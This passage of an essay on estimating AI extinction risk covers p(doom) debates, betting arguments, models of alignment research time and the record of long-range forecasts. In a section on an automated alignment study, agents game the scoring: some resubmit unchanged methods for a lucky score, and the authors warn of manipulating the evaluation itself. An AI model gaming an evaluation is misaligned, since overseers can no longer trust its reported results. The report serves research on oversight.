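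Chugg makes that complaint in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. If one person believes that work on AI safety will reduce extinction risk by 5% and another believes the reduction will be 10⁻¹⁹%, he sees no way to decide between them. A reader named Linch suggested looking at how well both people had predicted other things, since someone whose forecasts are poor at the 10% level has given no reason to trust them at one in ten billion. Linch conceded that checking calibration directly stops making sense for very small probabilities, possibly those of one in a thousand or less. Chugg said that he would rather judge the arguments themselves, and that numbers for unknowable events create a false sense of security.

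A person can give both a probability and the arguments for it. Mauricio, another critic of Masrani, agreed that someone's arguments are often more useful than their credence, but didn't see how this counted against Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which consists mostly of arguments. In 2024 Masrani and Chugg debated whether p(doom) means anything with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. They also discussed the calibration of prediction markets, which is relevant because each election or court case on such a market happens only once. If market prices match outcomes over many such questions, credences about one-off events can be informative. That wouldn't establish whether credences about an event decades away are informative too.

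### What the betting arguments prove

The usual defence of credences for one-off events comes from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who connected degrees of belief to bets in the 1920s and 1930s. A set of bets that is certain to lose money, like Anna's pair of tickets on the bridge, is called a Dutch book. Someone who bets in line with their credences is open to a Dutch book if those credences break the rules of probability, but not if they obey them.

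Philosophers disagree about what this establishes. Ramsey mentioned the losing bets only in passing, which has caused much confusion about what he meant to show, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. A person with inconsistent credences might never meet anyone clever enough to exploit the inconsistency. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of probability, imagines an eccentric bettor who instead offers the person bets that guarantee a profit. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the whole practice of judging credences by the losses they could lead to.

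Skyrms thinks that Ramsey used the bettor to dramatize a deeper fault in inconsistent credences, which is that a person's choice would depend on how the options were worded. People do have this fault when they estimate AI risk. In a survey that titotal describes, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2% when the question asked for a percentage. The median was 1 in 30 million when the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and first gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning. The two answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them is useless as a guide to what the respondents believed, let alone to the risk.

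Coherence doesn't make a credence accurate, though. The betting arguments give no reason to prefer either Chugg's 5% or his 10⁻¹⁹%, because each can be part of a consistent set of beliefs.

Betting arguments also don't show that a person must assign a single probability to an event. De Finetti's set-up requires a person to state one price and then buy or sell at that price. Without that requirement, someone who would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI arrives by 2040, and would sell it only for 40 cents or more, can decline to trade at any price in between without being exposed to a certain loss.

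Betting on extinction also has a practical problem, since nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky agreed to return 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%. But the terms are also those of a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who wanted to borrow at that rate might accept them without expecting doom at all.

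### Whether acting implies a number

Another defence of using probabilities is that people who refuse to give one still act as if they had one. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a precaution that is certain to prevent a $10 billion loss if the danger is real. If it declines, it acts as though the chance of the danger were below 0.1%. On this view, the company should state that figure so that others can examine it.

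In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani responds to a critic who thinks that any decision assigns relative values, at least implicitly, and that people might as well learn to assign them better. He denies that decision theory describes how people choose, or even how an ideally rational person should choose.

One can accept a limited version of the defence without settling that dispute. Inaction does carry assumptions that others can question, but an observer usually can't infer a particular probability from it. Declining the precaution implies only an upper limit of 0.1%, and only if the company was weighing costs against expected losses. If the company declined because the precaution was illegal, an observer learns nothing about what it thinks of the danger.

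### Narayanan and Kapoor's three routes

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has given a good enough reason for any particular estimate of AI extinction risk, though they don't claim that unique events lack probabilities. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a trusted model, or by offering a personal judgement, and they argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

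Induction needs a reference class of similar past events, and some classes are better guides than others. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. Car insurers might get estimates that differ by 20% or so depending on the records they choose, but that is accurate enough for insurance. The probability of a country leaving the euro is harder to estimate, though an analyst could look at other treaty withdrawals or at failed negotiations. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

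Researchers can deduce the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be for its dust to ruin farming worldwide. Models of AI are not based on any comparable theory. Some use estimates of the human brain's computing power to predict when machines will match it, but even a correct prediction would not show whether people will keep control.

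A lot of data doesn't make up for a missing theory. titotal took records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular mathematical curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population. The result was a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, the extension covers another seven, and a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

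The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it doesn't remove the need for induction or deduction, and only allows the forecaster to leave the reasoning out. In a 2022 tournament, well-informed participants gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a hundred, which is strong evidence that most of them are far from correct. Judgement may still contain some information, because people often combine scraps of evidence that fit no single reference class or model. A doctor does this with an unfamiliar set of symptoms but, unlike an AI forecaster, soon learns whether the judgement was right.

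Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. They point out that the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster considering a range of probabilities therefore has a reason to report one near the top. This criticism goes too far. Suppose Clara thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her overall credence is the average, about 0.5%, which is half the top figure but about fifty times the bottom one. This average correctly combines the two possibilities, so she should use it in an expected value calculation. It would be inflated only if she had given the 1% figure too much weight.

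### The number of trials needed

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record isn't enough to earn trust in forecasters' estimates of small risks when they can't explain their numbers. The true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never says less than 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance.

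When an event's true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (*q* − *p*)². For a cautious forecaster who never goes below 1% but is otherwise perfect, this difference is at most 0.0001, and it arises only on the one question in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%. Averaged over all questions, the cautious forecaster loses about a third of a millionth of a point. Luck changes the score on a single question by hundreds of thousands of times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each person would have to make around a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. With the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million.

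They conclude that exaggeration of small risks is undetectable. But their figures depend on giving the two forecasters different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and the trillion drops to about 100,000 on the same assumptions. It is faster still to look only at the cautious forecaster's lowest forecasts. If 230 unrelated events rated at 1% all fail to happen, the record favours one in a million over 1% by ten to one. An analyst could collect that many cases for bankruptcies or power cuts.

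The same method shows how much evidence it would take to test estimates of extinction risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of disaster in each trial at 1% and another puts it at 10%. Each trial without a disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. It therefore takes 25 independent trials without a disaster to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, since 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8. The number of trials needed rises quickly for smaller risks.

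| Higher estimate per trial | Lower estimate per trial | Quiet trials needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 25 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 255 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2,558 |

A single disaster would shift the odds by a factor of ten in favor of the 10% estimate over the 1% estimate. For most dangers, then, even a short record can be useful if it includes a disaster, but there is no such record for human extinction.

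Counting the years without an AI catastrophe doesn't give a reliable probability of one. Twenty-five such years are not 25 independent trials, because the same companies and methods carry over from one year to the next. A year with weak AI also provides little evidence about a year with superhuman AI. Smaller accidents do provide a series of events to count, but using them to estimate extinction risk requires a theory of how small failures relate to large ones, and the terrorism figures show that such extrapolation can be badly wrong.

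### Justifying policy to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than private forecasters. They argue that, unlike someone quoting odds on a horse race, a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why, and that in a liberal democracy its reasons should not depend on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would disadvantage people who benefit from open models.

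This principle gives a good reason to ask for more than a bare percentage, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, since advocates use high risk estimates to justify them. However, the principle may not always favour leaving AI companies alone. A company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could ask for a justification too.

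A reader of their essay noticed that uncertainty affects both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a policy would raise or lower it. They might answer that a comparison can be easier to support than an absolute figure, as it was for donors choosing between two AI projects, but they would still need evidence for the comparison. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

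A second reader raised a problem with p(doom) itself. The chance that an asteroid destroys civilization depends on whether people try to deflect it. If they are sure to deflect it, the overall risk is close to zero, but they still need to do the work. An analyst can calculate the asteroid risk with no human response, but the equivalent baseline for AI is hard to define because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Policymakers need to compare the risk with and without a given policy, which a single p(doom) doesn't let them do.

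Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026, saying that p(doom) had more influence on public debate than ever and that the estimates had become no more rigorous. In a new preface, they stressed that quantifying forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make regular forecasts about AI. They also do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and think that better evidence could in theory make estimates of the risk of extinction from AI usable.

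### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered the 2024 essay by defending the use of numbers even where no clear reference class exists. She argues in part that words are worse, citing 23 NATO officers whose interpretations of phrases such as "probably" and "almost certainly" varied widely. Calling AI risk "negligible" is also a claim about its probability, and a listener can't tell whether the speaker means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

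Stating a probability can make a disagreement visible, though it doesn't remove every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

Hickman also wanted forecasters to say how they would change their minds. In her example, one person puts AI extinction risk at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a present estimate of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure the person gave. The mistake supports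 a modest version of her general point, since nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would be worrying.

She cited the Russian invasion of Ukraine as evidence that changing forecasts can be useful. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, rose to 45% by late January and reached 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published articles confidently predicting opposite outcomes. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a forecast changing with news about a unique event, but everyone knew the outcome within three months, and forecasters could learn from earlier wars and troop build-ups.

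Hickman thinks people can already check whose views of AI are reliable by seeing who predicts its short-term progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worth making and that skill at them can be measured. They don't accept that this skill carries over to predicting extinction, just as success at predicting elections wouldn't make someone an authority on alien landings. Predicting AI progress is closer to the subject than predicting elections, but a person could forecast every new capability correctly and still be wrong about whether people would keep control of the resulting systems.

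Hickman thinks much of the value lies in identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe, so that governments can watch for them and decide in advance how to respond. Most of the objections do not rule out this use. A government does not need to agree on the probability of extinction before it prepares for an AI system that copies itself to outside computers, and it will learn within a reasonable time whether its forecasts of such events were accurate.

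## Models of how long alignment research will take

Because there are no past cases to count, a few writers have modelled how long alignment research will take by starting from the assumption that we know very little about it. Their models combine a guess about how hard the problem is with the amount of research people do before superhuman AI arrives.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how to plan for problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it repeats the same task many times, so people can estimate the cost. For a one-off research problem, they may not know the cost even to within a factor of ten.

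Cotton-Barratt assumed that each problem has a threshold *D*, the amount of work needed to solve it, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D*, so a person can only assign probabilities to its possible values. As a rough test of ignorance, he suggested that the person should never be more than 30% sure that *D* lies between any given amount and ten times that amount.

Someone this uncertain has little reason to favour one order of magnitude over the next. The simplest way to represent this is a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so that *D* is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Suppose the problem needs at least *a* and at most *b* researcher-years, a researcher-year being one person's work for a year. The chance of success after *x* researcher-years then follows in three steps:

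1. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from *a* to *b* is ln *b* − ln *a*, or ln(*b*/*a*).
2. After *x* researcher-years, the researchers have covered the distance from *a* to *x*, which is ln(*x*/*a*).
3. The probability is spread evenly along the scale, so the chance that *D* lies in the part already covered is that part's share of the whole.

chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

Doubling *x* adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction, so every doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by the same amount.

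Suppose *a* is 10 researcher-years and *b* is 10,000, values chosen only for illustration. Each doubling of the total research done then adds 0.69 ÷ 6.91, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success. If 100 people start work today, they will have done 500 researcher-years if AI arrives in 5 years, 1,500 if it arrives in 15 and 3,000 if it arrives in 30. The first row of the table gives their chance of success in each case, and the other rows change only *a* and *b*.

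| Least work needed | Most work needed | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 30 years | All three dates equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 57% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 35% | 59% | 74% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 34% | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 6% | 16% | 7% |

In the first row, moving the arrival date from 5 years away to 30 changes the answer by 26 points. Changing the bounds moves the last column from 7% to 95%. Even the first row assumes slightly too much knowledge by Cotton-Barratt's own test, because it gives each tenfold range a probability of one third. The formula shows what follows from a belief about difficulty, but it gives no basis for choosing among the rows.

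The table also assumes that no research has been done yet. If researchers have already done *z* researcher-years of work without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, *D* must be larger than *z*, so *z* replaces *a* in the formula. With 1,000 researcher-years already done and the original upper bound, the 71% falls to 39%. A long record of failure suggests that the problem is harder, although the failed work may have taught researchers something that the formula leaves out.

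Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound. Under this distribution, the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds after *z* without success is α/*z*, where α is a number that someone has to estimate. Under the log-uniform distribution, the chance is 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*b*/*z*)). Both chances are roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, but people may find it easier to guess the upper bound *b* than α. Both distributions assume that the problem has a solution. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible would multiply the 71% by 0.8, which gives 56%.

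In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt considered a whole field of problems instead of a single one. In that case, the logarithmic curve describes the total benefit of the research. This differs from the chance that the field has solved everything it needs to, because one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty.

### Working early or late

The rule treats a researcher-year in 2014 as equal to one in 2034. But in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because of a difficulty he called nearsightedness. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learns that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

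Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. An hour spent recruiting people might lead to a hundred hours of research later, and changing direction helps more before researchers have spent years going the wrong way. Ord therefore recommended recruitment, training and strategy for the next decade, and more of the technical work after that.

This advice relied on expert surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. If only five years remain, new recruits have little time to become productive and researchers already know much more about what they are dealing with, so Ord's reasoning would favour technical work now.

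Ord's essay ends with another reason to start technical work early, which Cotton-Barratt suggested to him. In the example given, an extra 100 researcher-years raise the chance of success by 2.6 percentage points if AI arrives in 5 years but by only 0.5 points if it arrives in 30, because much more research would have been done by then. It could therefore make sense to put as much of today's effort into preparing for an early arrival as for a late one, even if the early arrival were only a fifth as likely.

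Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He multiplied three ratios and asked colleagues at the institute to estimate each one:

- The probability of soon divided by the probability of later had a median of 0.22.
- The relevance of today's work to soon divided by its relevance to later had a median of 1.5.
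- The total work that later would receive divided by the total for soon had a median of 10.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. A different model, in which work today attracts more work in future, gave 0.66, which favours the later scenario. The individual estimates also varied widely, so the first model's product ranges from 0.12 with the lowest estimates to 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion, and he only weakly recommended paying more attention to early arrival. The case for that recommendation has since become stronger, because his "soon" period ends in 2035 and many forecasters now expect advanced AI before then.

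### McAleese's straight line

Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated the danger directly instead of modelling difficulty. He thought that if nobody had worked on alignment, superintelligent AI might have a 90% chance or more of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10%, assuming a serious effort to reduce it. McAleese chose 50%, halfway between the two, as the risk if superintelligent AI arrived in 2022. He then guessed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. If "solved" means a risk of about 1 in 1,000, solving the problem would take about 50 years.

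McAleese expected diminishing returns to slow the research, but he also expected more researchers and more relevant AI systems to speed it up. He guessed that these effects would combine to make progress roughly linear. The logarithmic rule also gives linear progress if the total amount of work grows by a fixed percentage each year. In the illustration, progress of one point a year would require the total to double every ten years. If the number of researchers stays fixed, each year adds less progress than the one before.

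He also argued that progress is linear on average, even if it is uneven. But the value of delaying AI by a year depends on what researchers would achieve in that year, which could be far from the average.

Delaying superintelligence also carries risk, because an aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers. McAleese distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as people remain exposed, from "step risks", which come with a single transition such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. Using Ord's estimates, he calculated that state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. He estimated that a year of alignment research reduces risk by about 300 times as much. Even if that reduction were ten times smaller, it would still be about 30 times larger than the added state risk.

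The comparison with other new technologies is much closer. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other future technologies add up to about 8% over the century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if the risk is spread evenly. If a year of alignment research removes one point of AI risk, delay is still clearly better, but if it removes only 0.1 points, the benefit and the added risk nearly cancel. McAleese considered an estimate within a factor of ten good enough, which is true for the comparison with asteroids but not for this one. The risk from new technologies also probably won't be spread evenly. A delay that lets someone develop an easily made pandemic weapon before aligned AI exists could add far more than 0.08 points of risk.

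### Work that more people cannot speed up

Both approaches leave out the order in which the work has to happen. The logarithmic rule treats 500 people working for one year as equal to 100 people working for five. Ord compared deep research to a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. If alignment has ten such stages that each take a year, no number of researchers can finish it in five years. A 30% chance of such an obstacle would lower the illustration's 57% to 40%. Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other, and the business examples he knew of suggested delays of a couple of years at most.

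Some research also can't begin until the right systems exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes this argument about the 2023 proposals to pause AI development. He compares studying alignment risks in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so he thinks researchers would have had little use for the extra time.

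Suppose, in the spirit of Ord's figure, that work done more than two years before AI arrives counts for only a tenth as much. The chance of success in the illustration becomes 45% if AI arrives in 5 years and 56% if it arrives in 30. The gap between the two dates shrinks from 26 points to 11, because work done in most of the extra 25 years counts for little. An extra year at the end would add 5.2 points in the five-year case, twice as much as without the discount. On this assumption, the chance of success depends less on when AI arrives than on how much time researchers have once the relevant systems exist.

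A harder problem is that researchers have no agreed test for whether alignment is solved. Cotton-Barratt assumes that people will know when they have reached the threshold. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because it would be unsafe to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the advanced system.

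Combining the results is also difficult, because the tests may share a blind spot. If each of three tests misses a dangerous system 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If they share a blind spot, all three could miss it one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that alignment researchers can count on correcting their mistakes as physicists did when experiments and a better theory led them to give up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium that carries light. In alignment, they say, people might release a dangerous system before they discover the mistake. A model of research time therefore needs both the probability that people finish and the probability that they wrongly believe they have finished.

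### Research done by AI

In the illustration, 100 people do all the work. AI systems that do alignment research could raise the total much faster than recruiting people could. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far current systems can do this research. The August 2026 study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used Anthropic's own models as the researchers.

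The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each one, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their findings but were not allowed to train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

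For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the people. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores were noisy, the highest is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

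In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This setup is closer to what a developer would need, since one AI is helping to align a stronger successor. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, which measured only the ten behaviours in the study.

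These results are good evidence that AI can speed up work on a known fault that can be scored reliably, but they are little evidence about faults that nobody has described yet or that appear only after days of work. Chen and colleagues point out that experiments on slow-appearing faults would take many long runs, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Their monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. They warn that an agent that pursued a high score more strongly might manipulate the evaluation itself.

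Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to spot in more difficult research, even if the AI agents doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so agreement among a thousand of them could be much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent researchers.

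Human checking limits the gain in speed as well. If people have to do half the work on each project, infinitely fast agents can only halve the time it takes. If people have to do a tenth, the project can go at most ten times faster.

AI also speeds up the development of AI. In the illustration, if it makes AI development and alignment research both ten times faster, AI that was five years away arrives in six months. The alignment researchers still complete the equivalent of 500 researcher-years by then, and their chance of success stays at 57%. If AI development becomes ten times faster but alignment research only twice as fast, they complete the equivalent of 100 researcher-years and their chance falls to 33%.

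### The value of an extra year or two

Amodei believes AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He argues that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for alignment. He does not give a probability.

Under the logarithmic model, he could be right if AI speeds up the research. With 100 human researchers and AI five years away, two extra years raise the chance of success from 57% to 62%. If AI raises the researchers' output in the fifth year to the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, the chance of success is 72% at the end of that year. Two more years at the new rate raise it to 84%, which removes nearly half of the remaining chance of failure. This large reduction depends on the bounds in the illustration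 and on AI-produced research being as good as human research.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Both views fit the model because the two men have different targets in mind. Going from 72% to 99% at the faster rate would take about eight more years.

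In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, though he opposed a pause. A research-time model fits this view because it gives a different probability for each choice about staffing and delay.

A policy also has to produce the intended delay. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's experimental 14-day period would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer period are very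 uncertain, but they are well short of a year.

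## How accurate long-range forecasts have been outside AI

Nobody can yet check the guesses about difficulty and research time that go into models of alignment research. But in other fields, some forecasts made decades ago can now be checked against what happened. Researchers can use them to estimate how quickly accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead, at least for the kinds of questions people asked at the time.

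### Expert Political Judgment

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking specialists in politics and economics for probabilities of future events, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each specialist answered about 17 kinds of question on each of four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. A typical question was whether a governing party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority. The options covered every possibility, so Tetlock knew how well random guessing would do.

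The short-term forecasts were for one or two years ahead, and most of the long-term ones were for three to five. Tetlock later wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people often cite as proof that longer forecasts are worthless. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), links to a table of them in its notes. By the conversion given there, the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in short-term outcomes and about 13% in longer-term ones. The average gap between their probabilities and the observed frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16.

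Forecasts were already not very accurate at shorter ranges, and accuracy did not fall sharply at five years. Experts did only slightly better than people answering outside their own field, and they had trouble beating a simple rule that past rates of change would continue.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about events up to 25 years away, and the last of these questions came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and they credit Muehlhauser with prodding them to do it.

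In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen of the forecasters counted as experts on nuclear weapons and nine as experts on borders.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always gives a 0% chance of change. The other always gives the rate at which change actually occurred, such as 12% for the nuclear questions over 25 years. The second rule is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

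| Questions | Years ahead | Always 0% | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

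The nuclear experts tied with the simple rules at 5 years but clearly beat them at 10 and 25. On borders, the experts and the other forecasters both beat the rules at every horizon, but the experts did no better than the others.

All the scores get worse at longer horizons, partly because more has changed after 25 years than after 5, which makes the questions harder even for the rule that uses the actual frequency. Both groups of forecasters still beat that rule at 25 years, but by less than at 10. The border forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the rule's at 5 and 10 years and about an eighth smaller at 25. The nuclear experts' error was about two-thirds smaller at 10 years and half as large at 25.

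Another measure is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear experts were right 98% of the time on 5-year forecasts and 97% on 25-year forecasts. Non-experts fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders both groups fell from about 86% to 75%.

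One commentator, Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Acquiring nuclear weapons fits this description, since a country needs the technical means and a reason strong enough to outweigh sanctions. Border changes have many local causes, which are harder to learn from other cases. Treisman also suggested that the long range can be easier to forecast than the short. For example, economic development has a more predictable effect on whether a country becomes democratic over a long period than over a brief one.

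### How much the 25-year study can support

The evidence for the nuclear experts' skill is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Over 25 years, the experts gave them an average chance of 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from non-experts, but they also gave Iran 52%. The main statistical test treats 126 comparisons as independent, although most of the countries appear six times.

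Tetlock and colleagues also calculate that a government that acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms for only 4% of the non-cases. But Pakistan was the only country on the lists to cross the line within five years of a forecast, so the 82% means that nine of the 11 experts asked in 1997 gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

The choice of questions also helped the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years, to give long-range forecasting "a sporting chance". Their results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but don't show how well people do on a typical long-range question.

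Their study also provides a way to test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. Anyone who gives probabilities of an AI catastrophe by several dates can run the same check. The risk from AI is unlikely to stay constant from one period to the next, though, so estimates that don't fit the formula would need an explanation but wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

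Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most for 25-year forecasts, probably because individuals' random errors were largest at that range. But averaging can't remove errors that all forecasters share.

### Vague wording and odd scoring rules

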